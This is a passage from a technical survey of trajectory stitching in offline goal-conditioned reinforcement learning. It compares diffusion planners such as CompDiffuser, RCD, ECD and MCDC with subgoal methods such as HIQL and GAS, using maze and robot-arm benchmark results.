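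Some of these figures are less certain than the table suggests. Luo and colleagues gave the agents more time in some mazes and reran the baselines there. HIQL scored 21 in their giant ant maze, against 2 in Park and colleagues' tests, but the MCDC paper reports 0 with the same 2,000 steps that Luo and colleagues allowed. Two other papers also report lower scores than CompDiffuser's original 67 for the humanoid in the giant maze. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026) obtained 44 for the same planner in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, a later paper that Luo co-wrote, and the MCDC paper reports 42.

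The maze plans also contain only the agent's position on the map. When Luo and colleagues added the ant's joint positions, success in the giant maze fell from 65% to 41%, and when they added velocities as well, it fell to 28%. They think this happened because a walking ant's joints move in complicated ways that are hard to predict over hundreds of steps. Another likely reason is that recordings cross far less often in 29 dimensions than in two, so the task is further from exact stitching.

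### When neighbouring chunks choose different routes

If one chunk takes the road to the left of a building and the next takes the road to its right, their average runs through the building. Lee and colleagues call this mode averaging, where a mode is one of several distinct options that the data supports. If the road were chosen at random for each of nine chunks, all nine would follow the same road in only one plan in 256. The exchange between neighbouring chunks makes a consistent route far more likely, but in the giant ant maze only 15 to 60% of CompDiffuser's plans avoided the walls, depending on the goal.

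Averaging is only part of the explanation. The MCDC paper reports a check of the first plan from each of 500 attempts per maze, before and after merging. In the giant ball maze, 73% of plans had every chunk clear of the walls, and merging then spoiled 23% of all plans. In the giant ant maze, only 36% of plans had every chunk clear, and merging spoiled another 10% of all plans. Most of the bad ant plans therefore contained a chunk that went through a wall before merging.

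Poor coordination between chunks can cause this too. Luo and colleagues show a nine-chunk plan in which several chunks barely moved. The chunk between them had to cover more distance than any recorded segment, so it cut through a wall. Neighbouring chunks can be mismatched in how far they travel as well as in which route they follow.

An older way to make the chunks agree is guided search. The planner CDGS generates many candidate plans, ranks them repeatedly during denoising and discards the worst. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this raised success in the giant ant maze from 67% to 83% but increased the time per plan from 9 to 57 seconds. Four papers from 2026 try to get the chunks to agree with less computation, without changing the trained network.

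### Comparing clean estimates instead of noisy ones

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling*, published in March, plan in camera images. They trace the trouble with averaging to the formula behind it. For two chunks of three frames that share the frame u₃, the formula is

$$p(u_1,\dots,u_5)=\frac{p(u_1,u_2,u_3)\;p(u_3,u_4,u_5)}{p(u_3)}$$

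The formula is exact if, given the shared frame, the earlier frames provide no further information about the later ones. A clear picture of the market square may meet this condition, but a blurred one could show any of several squares, so the streets before it still help predict the streets after it. GSC applies the formula throughout denoising, including to noisy frames, where it can fail even if it holds for clean ones.

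In every round, however, the network also estimates what the finished frames will look like. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates to measure the gap between the last frame of one chunk and the first frame of the next, along with the gaps at the start and the goal, and adjust all the chunks to shrink them. One version of the correction treats all the gaps as a single system of equations. Another works along the chain from the start and from the goal, holding one side of each join fixed as a target for the other. Using both worked better than using either alone.

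The tests paired several starting arrangements of objects with an equal number of goals, and demonstrations were recorded for only some of the pairs. Across four simulated robot scenes, 18 pairs had demonstrations and 82 did not.

| Method | Pairs with demonstrations (%) | Pairs without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned diffusion policy | 56 | 15 |
| CompDiffuser | 17 | 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 59 | 54 |

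The diffusion policy, which generates short sequences of actions, did well only on the pairs it had seen. CompDiffuser did almost as well on new pairs as on seen ones, so it was already recombining the demonstrations. Agreement on clean frames mainly made the plans good enough to carry out. On a real robot arm, the new method succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at two demonstrated tasks and 18 of 20 at two new ones. Zhang and colleagues did not report CompDiffuser's results on the arm.

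### Steering away from unfamiliar segments

Lee and colleagues published Refining Compositional Diffusion (RCD) in May. In each round of denoising, the program estimates the finished plan, adds some noise back to it, and has the network clean each chunk again. A chunk that follows a known road comes back almost unchanged. A chunk that runs through the building comes back closer to one of the roads, so the difference is large. If τ̂ is the estimated plan and τ̂′ the result of this second cleaning, the program lowers

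$$\lVert\hat\tau-\hat\tau'\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathcal E_{\text{overlap}}$$

where the second term is the average squared gap between neighbouring chunks in the states they share, and λ sets its weight. The network cleans each chunk separately, so an unusual combination of familiar chunks should incur little penalty. A test of whole trajectories would push the plan back towards copying.

Using the same trained network as CompDiffuser, RCD raised the success rate from 69% to 100% with the ball in the giant maze, from 67% to 89% with the ant, and from 44% to 62% with the humanoid. Using the reconstruction term alone gave success rates of 95% with the ball and 79% with the ant. RCD took about 5 seconds per plan, compared with 8 or 9 for CompDiffuser, because it updates all the chunks at once.

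RCD also improved results outside the mazes. When its plans included the state of the robot arm and every cube, it succeeded in 85, 60 and 55% of attempts with two, three and four cubes, compared with 75, 51 and 48% for CompDiffuser. Park and colleagues' baselines all scored 0 with four cubes, but the diffusion planners used a separate value-trained policy to choose the arm's actions, so their lead over the baselines is weak evidence of how much planning contributed. Still, the planners must have handled some unfamiliar arrangements of cubes as well as joining familiar segments.

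With 64 × 64 images of the ant maze as input, results improved only slightly, from 55 to 63% in the medium maze and from 15 to 18% in the large one.

### Letting the middle of a chunk move its ends

In *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (June 2026), Sun, Mishra and colleagues found a mathematical fault in the usual way of joining chunks. The network predicts the middle of a chunk from its boundary states, so the middle changes when a boundary moves. But if the predicted middle is impossible, nothing adjusts the boundary in response.

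Their method, ECD, gives each chunk an energy that is low when its states match the network's prediction. Leaving out the weights for overlapping states, it is

$$E_k=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x_k-\mu_k(c_k)\rVert^2$$

where x_k holds the chunk's current states, c_k its boundary states, μ_k(c_k) the prediction made from that boundary, and σ the noise level. ECD adds up the energies of all the chunks and moves the whole plan towards a lower total.

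The smallest example has one middle state x and one boundary state b, and the network predicts that x equals b. With σ = 1, the energy is (x − b)²/2. Lowering it pulls x towards b and b towards x equally, but ordinary stitching applies only the pull on x. No energy function can produce this one-sided pull, so the stitched updates do not correspond to any probability distribution over whole plans. Sun and colleagues proved that the same problem arises under general conditions, and they call the missing pull the boundary reaction.

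Calculating this pull exactly requires working backwards through the network in every round. A faster approximation assumes that each state depends mainly on the states just before and after it. In the giant ball maze, this cut planning time from 17 to 8 seconds and lowered success only from 86% to 84%.

In the ECD paper's own tests, ECD scored 84% to CompDiffuser's 77% in the giant ball maze and 82% to 72% in the giant ant maze. It took about as long as CompDiffuser with the ball, but 25 seconds rather than 17 with the ant. When the plan included the ant's joint positions, ECD still led, 51% to 41%.

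### Starting neighbouring chunks from similar noise

MCDC, from November, changes only the random noise at the start. CompDiffuser draws separate noise for each chunk, and the noise influences which road a chunk takes. MCDC mixes noise from several sources instead. At the settings for the mazes, a chunk with two neighbours starts from

$$\epsilon_k=\sqrt{0.15}\,\epsilon_{\text{all}}+\sqrt{0.4}\,\epsilon_{\text{left}}+\sqrt{0.4}\,\epsilon_{\text{right}}+\sqrt{0.05}\,\epsilon_{\text{own}}$$

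All the chunks share the first noise term. Each chunk shares the next two terms with its neighbours, one with each, and the last term is unique to it. The numbers under the square roots add up to 1, so each chunk's noise has the same distribution as in training. The correlation between two adjacent middle chunks is 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55.

In a simplified model where one feature of the noise decides between two roads, neighbours with correlation χ choose the same road with probability

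$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\chi$$

The chance that two neighbouring chunks agree is 50% for independent noise and about 69% for noise with a correlation of 0.55. Across nine chunks, the expected number of disagreements falls from 4 to about 2.4, which would still ruin most plans. The real planner does much better than this model, presumably because the chunks keep influencing each other during denoising. The model is also rough because the shared noise applies to the same position in both chunks, so it does not make the end of one chunk resemble the start of the next.

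The measurements are therefore better evidence than the formula. The MCDC paper reports that the share of first plans that avoided walls rose from 51% to 85% in the giant ball maze and from 28% to 85% in the giant ant maze. Success rose from 68% to 78% in the ball maze and from 65% to 77% in the ant maze, with no meaningful change in planning time. In the open soccer arena, success rose from 67% to 83%.

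### The repairs on the same test

Scores from the separate papers are hard to compare because each group used its own setup, and CompDiffuser itself varies between them. The MCDC paper reports tests of ECD and RCD alongside its own method on four OGBench stitch tasks, with success rates in per cent.

| Task | CompDiffuser | ECD | RCD | MCDC | RCD with MCDC noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 84 | 79 | 91 | 96 | 96 |
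| Ant, giant maze | 65 | 81 | 75 | 77 | 88 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 74 | 57 | 72 | 80 | 80 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 42 | 46 | 53 | 55 | 58 |

All three repairs helped in the giant mazes, but ECD did worse than plain CompDiffuser in both large mazes. RCD scored 75 with the ant in the giant maze, compared with 89 in Lee and colleagues' tests, even though CompDiffuser scored about the same in both sets of tests. Methods often score best when their designers test them, so the ranking in this table is not settled. A more informative result is that adding MCDC's noise improved RCD on all four tasks, and improved ECD too, which suggests that the methods correct partly different errors.

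A much simpler remedy also works when a map is available, which it isn't for a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen. Discarding any of 40 candidate plans that crossed a wall raised CompDiffuser's success in the giant ant maze from 65% to 74%, close to MCDC's 77% without the filter. Combining MCDC with the filter raised success to 85%.

### Chunks, frequent replanning or one whole plan

CompDiffuser is one of several ways to keep distant parts of a plan from determining each other. Clark and Shkurti compare it with Diffusion Policy and their own Eq-Net. Diffusion Policy generates a short sequence of actions, carries out part of it and then generates a new one, while Eq-Net generates the whole plan.

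They explain all three by locality and shift equivariance. Diffusion Policy is local because its network handles only a short stretch at a time, and roughly shift equivariant because the network must be able to start from any moment in a task. CompDiffuser has much the same properties, since one network generates every chunk and only a chunk's neighbours influence it directly. Eq-Net matched them both on the manipulation tasks, so generating short pieces is not the only way to get recombination.

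A policy that plans only a few steps ahead has no plan that extends to a distant goal, so it needs another source of direction. Planning in chunks carries information back from the goal, but the joins between chunks can fail. In the giant ball maze, merging spoiled nearly a third of the CompDiffuser plans whose chunks were all sound. A whole-sequence planner has nothing to merge, and Clark and Shkurti also value its simplicity, but someone still has to choose the length of the plan.

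CompDiffuser's results depend partly on replanning. Without it, success in the giant maze fell from 68% to 53% with the ball and from 65% to 27% with the ant. Some of the stitching behind its main scores may therefore happen between successive plans rather than within one.

*Stitching Sub-trajectories with Conditional Diffusion Model for Goal-Conditioned Offline RL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced SSD, an earlier method that combines short segments with a value function. Its diffusion model generates one short segment of states and actions, given the goal and a learned value that reflects how likely the agent is to reach that goal and how soon. The agent carries out the first few actions, and then the model generates another segment. Half the goals in training come from outside the segment, and SSD learns the value for these by temporal-difference updates.

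SSD needs neither a fixed plan length nor a chain of chunks, because the value guides it. On a version of D4RL's large ball maze with changing goals, it scored 193, compared with 132 for Diffuser and 146 for the best of the other methods. Kim and colleagues trained it on D4RL's ordinary data, which already contains most of the test pairs. The result therefore shows that SSD follows good routes efficiently, but is weaker evidence that it can find routes missing from the data.

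### Choosing the number of chunks

The user has to set the number of chunks in advance, and in OGBench it differs by maze and agent. CompDiffuser still works with a few too many, because the plan uses up the extra steps by moving back and forth. Too few chunks are worse. One route across the giant maze needs at least eight, and plans with three to six still began at the start and ended at the goal but had gaps in the middle.

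Choosing a good plan length therefore requires a rough idea of how long the trip is. A TD value function estimates this, whereas CompDiffuser learns nothing about it from short segments. RCD has the same limitation, and Lee and colleagues suggest trying several lengths and checking the reconstruction error. That would add to the planning time, which is already a concern. Luo and colleagues report 1.5 seconds for a plan of three chunks and 5 seconds for nine, compared with 0.23 seconds for Decision Diffuser, and each replan adds to the total.

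### Following the plan, and gaps in the data

An agent can fail because it cannot follow a sound plan. Without replanning, RCD succeeded in 98% of attempts with the ball in the giant maze but only 69% with the ant, although both kinds of plan were paths on the same map. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the ant had a good route but failed to make a right turn and got stuck. Changing how far ahead the inverse dynamics model's target lay made little difference, with success in the giant ant maze staying between 60 and 68% for targets 8 to 28 steps ahead. Replanning raised RCD's score with the ant to 89%, so much of the remaining difficulty was in recovering from errors in following the plan.

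None of these methods can supply a movement that the chunk model never learned. Suppose a river separates the harbour from the hospital and no logged trip crosses it. Asked for a trip between them, CompDiffuser will still return a plan that starts and ends in the right places, because both endpoints are inputs. Some chunk in the middle will have to jump across the river. The MCDC paper acknowledges that better-coordinated noise cannot help in such a case. RCD's reconstruction error should be high for that chunk, so it might give a warning before the van sets off.

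## Reaching distant goals through subgoals

Diffusion planners such as CompDiffuser plan the whole route before the agent moves. An agent can instead head for a series of intermediate targets, called subgoals. For example, a driver crossing a large town to reach a hospital can head first for the square, then for a bridge, and for the hospital itself only in the last few streets.

A subgoal may only make a recorded route easier to follow, or it may lead the agent onto a route that no log contains. To form a new route by joining two recorded ones, a method needs information that they pass through the same state. Subgoal methods get this information from different sources, and some have no source for it.

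### Why distance makes each step harder to choose

Suppose the hospital is 100 minutes away and the van takes one wrong turn. It can turn round, so the mistake adds only about two minutes to the journey. A learned value function has to be accurate enough to detect that difference, and its errors tend to grow with distance. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio.

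They illustrate it with an agent on a straight line that moves one unit left or right at each step and receives −1 until it reaches the goal. At a distance of T steps, the true value is −T. The learned value is

$$\hat V=-T(1+\sigma z)$$

where z is a separate random draw from the standard normal distribution for each pair of state and goal. With σ = 0.1, the typical error is 10 at a distance of 100 steps and 1 at a distance of 10.

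A flat policy aims directly for the goal by comparing the values of the two neighbouring states. In a two-level policy, the upper level compares subgoals k steps to either side, and the lower level compares the neighbouring states by their distance from the chosen subgoal. The table shows these comparisons for a goal 100 steps away and subgoals 10 steps away.

| Comparison | True values | Difference | Typical error in the difference | Chance of choosing wrongly |
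|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | −99 and −101 | 2 | 14.1 | 44% |
| Upper policy | −90 and −110 | 20 | 14.2 | 8% |
| Lower policy | −9 and −11 | 2 | 1.4 | 8% |

For the flat policy, the general formula is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Replacing T with T/k gives the upper policy's error, and replacing it with k gives the lower policy's. The two-level policy therefore moves the wrong way at most 16% of the time, while the flat policy is barely better than a coin toss.

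The bound depends heavily on the spacing of the subgoals. It rises to 24% when they are 5 or 20 steps away, and returns to 44% at 1 or 100 steps because one of the two policies again has to solve the original problem.

The model probably overestimates the benefit because it assumes independent errors. A smooth network makes similar errors at neighbouring states, and these largely cancel when a flat policy compares those states. Park and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. They also measured how often policies chose the correct action in image-based mazes absent from training. For goals at least 50 steps away, a flat policy was right 47.5% of the time and HIQL 59.9%. A two-level policy with subgoals only one step ahead scored 47.2%, no better than the flat one, as the model predicts. The scores varied by up to 10 points between training runs, so the gain is likely but its size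 is uncertain.

### Two policies from one value function

HIQL first learns a single value function V(s, g) by TD learning. Half the training goals come from later in the same trajectory, 30% are random states from the whole dataset, and the rest are the current state. Let s be a recorded state, a the recorded action there, s′ the next state and w the state k steps later. HIQL then trains the upper policy πʰ and the lower policy πˡ to maximise the averages of

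$$e^{\beta[V(w,g)-V(s,g)]}\log\pi^h(w\mid s,g)$$

$$e^{\beta[V(s',w)-V(s,w)]}\log\pi^\ell(a\mid s,w)$$

Both policies are trained by weighted cloning. The upper policy copies the state that the recorded agent reached k steps later, with more weight on states that are closer to the goal. The lower policy copies the recorded action, with more weight on actions that led towards the subgoal. The number β sets how strongly the values affect the weights. In practice, the upper policy outputs the subgoal as a ten-number code from a layer of the value network, which makes the method usable with images.

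This arrangement can produce the missing trip from the harbour to the hospital. Some of the upper policy's training goals are random, so it can train on an example with the harbour as the state, the hospital as the goal and the square as the subgoal. The square lies k steps later in the harbour log, and TD learning has already given it a high value for reaching the hospital. The lower policy then only has to drive from the harbour to the square, which a van did in the logs. HIQL gets its information about which places connect from the TD values, and the subgoals make those values easier to use. This is probably why HIQL did so much better than GCIVL on OGBench's large stitch maze, although the two learn nearly the same values.

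On D4RL's large ant maze, HIQL scored 86 to 88, while a flat policy with the same kind of value function scored 51 to 57. In a maze twice the size, HIQL scored 39 to 53 and the flat policy 22 to 30. Since D4RL's mazes hardly test stitching, these gains mainly show that subgoals make long trips easier. On the mixed kitchen data, which contains no complete demonstration, HIQL scored 68 and the flat policy 51. Each of the four items is worth 25 points, so HIQL completed fewer than three on average.

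Only the lower policy has to be trained on data that records the agent's actions. When Park and colleagues removed the action labels from three quarters of the trajectories, HIQL's score stayed at 89 in the large maze but fell from 53 to 38 in the even larger one.

### Two levels without values

Training both levels by plain cloning is one way to separate the effect of the subgoals from that of the values. The upper policy learns to predict the state k steps ahead, given the goal, and the lower policy learns to predict the action, given that state. Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) ran this method on OGBench alongside HIQL and their own method, GAS, in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives success rates with the ant, in per cent.

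| Maze | Data | Flat cloning | Two-level cloning | HIQL | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | stitch | 43 | 66 | 92 | 98 |
| Large | navigate | 23 | 44 | 90 | 93 |
| Large | stitch | 2 | 11 | 72 | 96 |
| Giant | navigate | 0 | 7 | 67 | 78 |
| Giant | stitch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 88 |
| Large | explore | 0 | 0 | 3 | 94 |

Adding a subgoal level to cloning nearly doubled its success rate on the large maze's navigate data, which include long trips. On the stitch data for the same maze, it succeeded only 11% of the time, and in the giant maze it never succeeded. We would expect these results if the cloned subgoals mostly made recorded routes easier to follow. HIQL's higher success rate on the stitch data suggests that its value function makes the new connections, although the value function also helps it choose among recorded routes.

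Waypoint Transformer belongs with the cloning methods. In it, Badrinath, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023), in *Waypoint Transformer*, train a network W to predict where the recorded agent was K steps later, by minimising

$$\lVert W(s_t,g)-s_{t+K}\rVert^2$$

A transformer then clones the recorded actions, with the predicted waypoints in place of the final goal. Neither network uses a value function.

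Badrinath and colleagues motivate the use of subgoals with a chain of states in which the recorded agent either stays put or moves one state forward. If the agent stays put 90% of the time, a policy cloned from its data with the final goal as input also moves forward on only 10% of steps. Suppose the policy is instead given the next state as the target to reach in five steps. In the matching training examples, the agent moved forward exactly once in five steps, and that move was equally likely to be any of the five, so the policy moves forward 20% of the time and finishes in half as many steps.

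The example covers only the easier kind of improvement, because every recorded trajectory in the chain eventually reaches the goal. It also assumes that the program supplies a good waypoint. A network trained with the squared error above would instead predict the average position after five steps, which is only half a state ahead.

In D4RL's large ant maze, adding waypoints raised the same transformer's score from 33.0 to 72.5 on one dataset. Badrinath and colleagues consider this a stitching task because fewer than 5% of the trajectories through the start or target region continue into the other, but those few may still include some complete routes. On the mixed kitchen data, Waypoint Transformer scored 70.9, which again amounts to fewer than three items on average.

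The waypoint network's training goals come from later in the same trajectory, as they do for an ordinary cloned policy, so neither has a training example of the trip from the harbour to the hospital.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-Conditioned Predictive Coding for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy a short numerical code for the whole path ahead instead of a single state as a waypoint. They hide all the future states in a recorded trajectory and some of the past ones, then train a transformer to reconstruct the hidden states from the visible ones and the goal. All the information has to pass through the code, so the code comes to describe a likely path to the goal. They then freeze the transformer and train a small network to predict the recorded action from the current state, the goal and the code.

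Zeng and colleagues compared five versions of the reconstruction task and found that this one gave the best policies. Its performance was competitive on the ant mazes, the kitchen and simulated walking, and it helped most on long tasks. The code works as an implicit plan, but it is learned from whole recorded trajectories, without separate information about where two of them connect.

### Sparse plans with the gaps filled in

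A diffusion planner can produce a whole series of waypoints at once. Hierarchical Diffuser (Chen et al., 2024) uses one diffusion model to generate widely spaced states and another to fill in the states between them. Both learn by removing noise from recorded trajectories, at different time scales. *Mixed-Density Diffuser* (Stambaugh and Rao, 2026) lists higher D4RL scores for Hierarchical Diffuser than for the original Diffuser, with averages of 72.5 against 54.1 on the kitchen tasks and 139.9 against 119.5 in the ball mazes. On one large ant-maze dataset, Hierarchical Diffuser scored 83.6 against 27.3.

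Reaching distant goals may not require a two-level structure. Lu and colleagues' planner uses a single diffusion model that skips steps, and it scored 203.6 with the ball in the large maze, compared with 128.4 for Hierarchical Diffuser. Stambaugh and Rao also use a single model, but with uneven gaps. In the kitchen, their plans contain a state every 4 steps for the first 40 steps and every 6 steps after that, so 32 states cover 166 steps. They argue that two separately trained models use more memory and that errors in the sparse plan compound with errors in filling it in.

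The kitchen scores are also a useful check on stitching. The new planner scored 99.7 on the partial data, where it could copy complete demonstrations, but 75.0 on the mixed data, equivalent to completing three of the four items every time. Better spacing helped the planner reproduce recorded behaviour almost perfectly, but there is little sign that it could assemble the full four-item sequence, which was missing from the mixed data.

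A sparse planner learns which states connect only through the recombination its network allows. Skipping steps could reduce this recombination, because a window of three planned states then covers a much longer stretch of the trajectory. By Clark and Shkurti's reasoning, this makes the network less local and more likely to copy training trajectories. Tests on D4RL's mazes cannot establish whether this happens.

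### Searching a graph of states

GAS replaces the upper policy with a map. Baek and colleagues first use TD learning to measure the distance between states in time steps, as ASTRO does. The rest of the method has four steps:

1. The program groups nearby states from all trajectories into nodes, spaced about 8 steps apart in the ant mazes.
2. It connects two nodes with an edge if their learned distance is no more than the same 8 steps, whether or not any recorded trajectory passed through both.
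3. For a new goal, Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, calculates the distance from every node to that goal.
4. At each step, the agent heads for the node within reach that gives the shortest total route, and a lower policy chooses the action.

If the harbour and mill logs both include states close to the square, those states fall into the same node or neighbouring ones. The graph then contains a path from the harbour to the hospital, so GAS can build a route that no trajectory contains. It still depends on TD learning to identify which nearby states really connect.

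The graph makes better use of the learned distances by relying only on short ones, which the search adds up to measure a long route. In the earlier model, a direct estimate over 100 steps has a typical error of 10. Ten estimates over 10 steps have a typical error of 1 each, and if these errors are independent, their sum has a typical error of only about 3.2.

In the giant stitch maze, GAS, which uses a graph to choose subgoals, scored 88%, while HIQL scored 1%. Baek and colleagues also tested HHILP, which uses the same kind of learned distance as GAS but trains an upper policy to choose subgoals. It scored 34 in the large stitch maze and 0 in the giant one, so a good distance measure is not enough by itself. GAS and HHILP also train their lower policies differently, so the graph may not explain the whole gap between them.

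GAS also discards states from inefficient stretches of a trajectory. It compares where the agent was after 8 recorded steps with where it was once it had travelled a learned distance of 8. If the two lie in nearly the same direction from the starting state, the agent was moving purposefully, and GAS keeps that state. This left only 2 to 8% of states for building the graph in the tasks Baek and colleagues examined. Without the filter, success fell from 94% to 75% on the large explore data and from 88% to 75% on the giant stitch data. Even the unfiltered graph did far better than HIQL.

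Images remain harder for GAS, which scored 56 in the giant stitch maze and 15 on the large explore data when the ant received only images. Its distance measure is also the same in both directions, so like SCoTS, it cannot represent a path that can be travelled only one way.

### Choosing how far ahead to jump

HIQL and GAS fix the spacing of subgoals in advance. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, June 2026) introduces VAST, a method that learns the spacing and the subgoal together.

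Some TD methods update a value from several recorded steps at once, so information travels a long distance in fewer updates. The five-state example shows why a fixed number of steps can prevent stitching. The harbour log goes from state 2 through the square (state 3) to the school (state 5). A two-step update at state 2 uses the value of the school, which is 0 when the goal is the hospital. It skips the square, where the route to the hospital branches off, so state 2 keeps a value of 0. A one-step update gives state 2 the correct value of 0.81.

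VAST learns a function G(s, s′, k) that estimates the reward earned between state s and state s′, k steps later. Part of its training target is the reward actually recorded. The other part requires the estimate for a long stretch to equal the sum of the estimates for two shorter ones, with the later one discounted. VAST then updates the value function towards

$$\max_{k,\;s_k}\Big[G(s,s_k,k)+\gamma^k V(s_k)\Big]$$

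The method can take a short jump to the square and longer jumps where no paths branch off. A diffusion or flow model, which Zheng and colleagues call the stitching policy, proposes pairs of subgoal and horizon. It is trained on states k steps apart in the same trajectory, weighted by this target. A lower-level policy, trained by behavioural cloning, generates several candidate actions towards the subgoal, and a Q-function selects the best.

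Each jump that VAST proposes imitates a jump within one trajectory, but the value V(s_k) can contain information from every trajectory that passes through s_k. VAST can therefore create routes that are absent from the data. Like HIQL, it learns how trajectories connect through its value updates. In a small grid example from Zheng and colleagues, flexible jumps combine the good parts of two poor paths, while three-step updates mix a good first move with a later penalty and reject both.

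They tested VAST on 50 single-goal OGBench tasks, in ten groups of five. The table compares VAST with one-step and five-step versions of FQL, the flow-based TD method that Yu and colleagues also used. The last column gives the highest score among all eight competing methods.

| Tasks | FQL, one step | FQL, five steps | VAST | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 30 | 4 | 75 | 67 |
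| Three cubes | 1 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 buttons | 15 | 27 | 46 | 31 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 buttons | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Ant, large maze | 82 | 80 | 81 | 93 |
| Ant, giant maze | 11 | 37 | 20 | 37 |

Five-step updates reduced FQL's score on the two-cube task from 30 to 4 but more than tripled it in the giant maze. No single fixed length suited both tasks, which supports the case for a flexible one. VAST had the highest average on both the six easier groups (64, against 59 for the runner-up) and the four harder ones (12 against 7). But it was not the best method in either ant maze, so a flexible horizon alone did not solve the problem of reaching distant goals.

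On the 4 × 5 puzzle (not shown in the table), VAST scored 20 in every training run. The simplest explanation is that it always solved one of the five goals and never the other four. Choosing a better subgoal cannot help much if the values are wrong for most of the unfamiliar button patterns along the way.

### Policies that gain nothing from subgoals

If a policy were good enough, splitting a trip into stages would make no difference. At the harbour, it would take the same turn for the hospital as for the square. Myers and colleagues call this *planning invariance* and define it as

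$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi(a\mid s,w)$$

where w is the waypoint that a planner would choose on the way from s to g. HIQL's lead over GCIVL suggests that ordinary flat policies do not have this property.

Planning invariance can extend a policy's skill from short trips to long ones. Suppose a policy is optimal for every trip under 15 minutes, and the goal is 28 minutes away with the square halfway along the best route. A planning-invariant policy takes the same action as it would if the square were the goal. The square is only 14 minutes away, so that action is optimal. The same argument applies after each move, so the policy is optimal for trips under 30 minutes. Repeating the argument extends this to an hour, then two hours, and so on. Myers and colleagues call this horizon generalisation, and their proof requires the policy to be optimal for short trips everywhere.

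One proposed way to get planning invariance is to choose actions by a *quasimetric*, a distance that, like QRL's, obeys the triangle inequality and can differ between the outward and return trips. The network's structure then provides the information that the two logs connect. But the network still has to learn the short distances correctly and recognise the square in both logs.

No trained network meets the condition perfectly, so Myers and colleagues measure how quickly success declines using η, the fraction of the success rate that remains each time the distance doubles. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for contrastive methods that used ordinary straight-line distance between learned codes, and about 0.8 for CMD-1, a contrastive method with a quasimetric network. If η stayed constant over three doublings, success would fall to about 13% of its starting level with an η of 0.5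 and 51% with an η of 0.8.

Myers and colleagues also add up success over all distances and show that the total is infinite once η reaches 0.5. This result is weaker than it sounds, because at exactly 0.5 success still shrinks towards zero as distance grows. The total is infinite because each doubling of distance adds twice as many distances to the sum.

The policy that did best in the navigation task also gained least from an added planner, which supports the link between the two properties. A random policy is the exception. A planner cannot change its actions because they never depend on the goal, but it often fails to reach even the nearest goals. Planning invariance can only extend the ability a policy already has at short range.

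The results are less clear-cut for a walking robot. Myers and colleagues trained an ant-like robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. The training method and the network both affected how much the success rate fell with distance, and no method generalised perfectly. CMD-1 did better than a standard contrastive network with the ant-like robot in a winding maze and with a humanoid.

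QRL's scores on fixed datasets are one test of quasimetrics. When Park and colleagues replaced long trajectories with short ones, QRL's score with the ball fell from 86 to 84 in the large maze and from 68 to 50 in the giant one. With the ant, it fell steeply in both mazes. One explanation is that short trips are easy to master with a rolling ball and hard with a walking ant, so only the ball comes close to meeting the proof's condition. The ant's larger state could also make the distances harder to learn, and these scores do not separate the two causes.

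### How subgoals go wrong

If subgoals are too close together, the upper policy still has to solve the problem of reaching a distant goal, and if they are too far apart, the lower policy does. HIQL generally did best with subgoals 25 to 50 steps ahead and did poorly at 5 steps or fewer. Waypoint Transformer did best at about 30 steps in the large ant maze. In the giant stitch maze, GAS succeeded 81% of the time with a spacing of 4, 88% at 8, 80% at 12 and 69% at 16. GAS tolerates a moderate error in the spacing, but the best value differs between tasks. Baek and colleagues used a spacing of 48 for GAS in OGBench's Scene task, where a robot arm operates a drawer, a window and locks.

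A good subgoal is also useless if the lower policy cannot reach it. Baek and colleagues trained one version of GAS's lower policy to move in random directions in the space of learned distances, instead of towards states that the recorded agent later reached. Success in the giant stitch maze fell from 88% to 5%. In the Scene task, they trained the lower policy on states a fixed number of recorded steps ahead, but still spaced the graph's nodes by learned distance. Success fell from 74% to 18%, because the policy had to pursue subgoals unlike those in its training.

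When events are random, HIQL tends to treat a lucky jump as the result of a good decision, so it can pick a subgoal that no action reliably leads to. GAS learns its distances in a similar way, and VAST takes a maximum over the states that followed, so both could make the same mistake.

HIQL, CRL and QRL all scored lower in OGBench's teleport maze, where teleporters have random outcomes, than in its large maze. With the ant and long trajectories, HIQL's score fell from 91 to 42, while CRL's fell only from 83 to 53. With the ball, QRL's score fell from 86 to 4. Park and colleagues attribute CRL's advantage to its Monte Carlo values, which average over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

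Finally, the subgoal may be impossible to reach. Waypoint Transformer and Zeng and colleagues' method both minimise a squared error, so where recorded routes pass a building on either side, the best prediction can be a point inside it. Badrinath and colleagues found that once the waypoint network's error was large enough, the score dropped to between 35 and 45, little better than with no waypoints. The policy could still make some progress. A false edge in GAS's graph, such as a join through a wall, could do more damage. If the shortest path to the hospital uses that edge, the agent will keep heading for the wall.

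## Whether larger networks and more data are enough

Most of the methods so far help a model join trajectories by adding, for example, a value function or a graph of subgoals. Some researchers expect stitching to come from training bigger networks on more data, which is largely how language and image models improved. On this view, stitching is ordinary generalisation by a network that treats similar places alike. Others hold that stitching needs TD learning or a substitute for it, because more logs from the same drivers will never include the missing trip.

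The evidence is mixed. More data and layers hardly helped Decision Transformer in Ghugare and colleagues' mazes, but much deeper networks have reached goals farther away than any they were trained on. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers scaled up different things and because only some tests stayed within the support of the training data.

### TD and Monte Carlo learning on a grid

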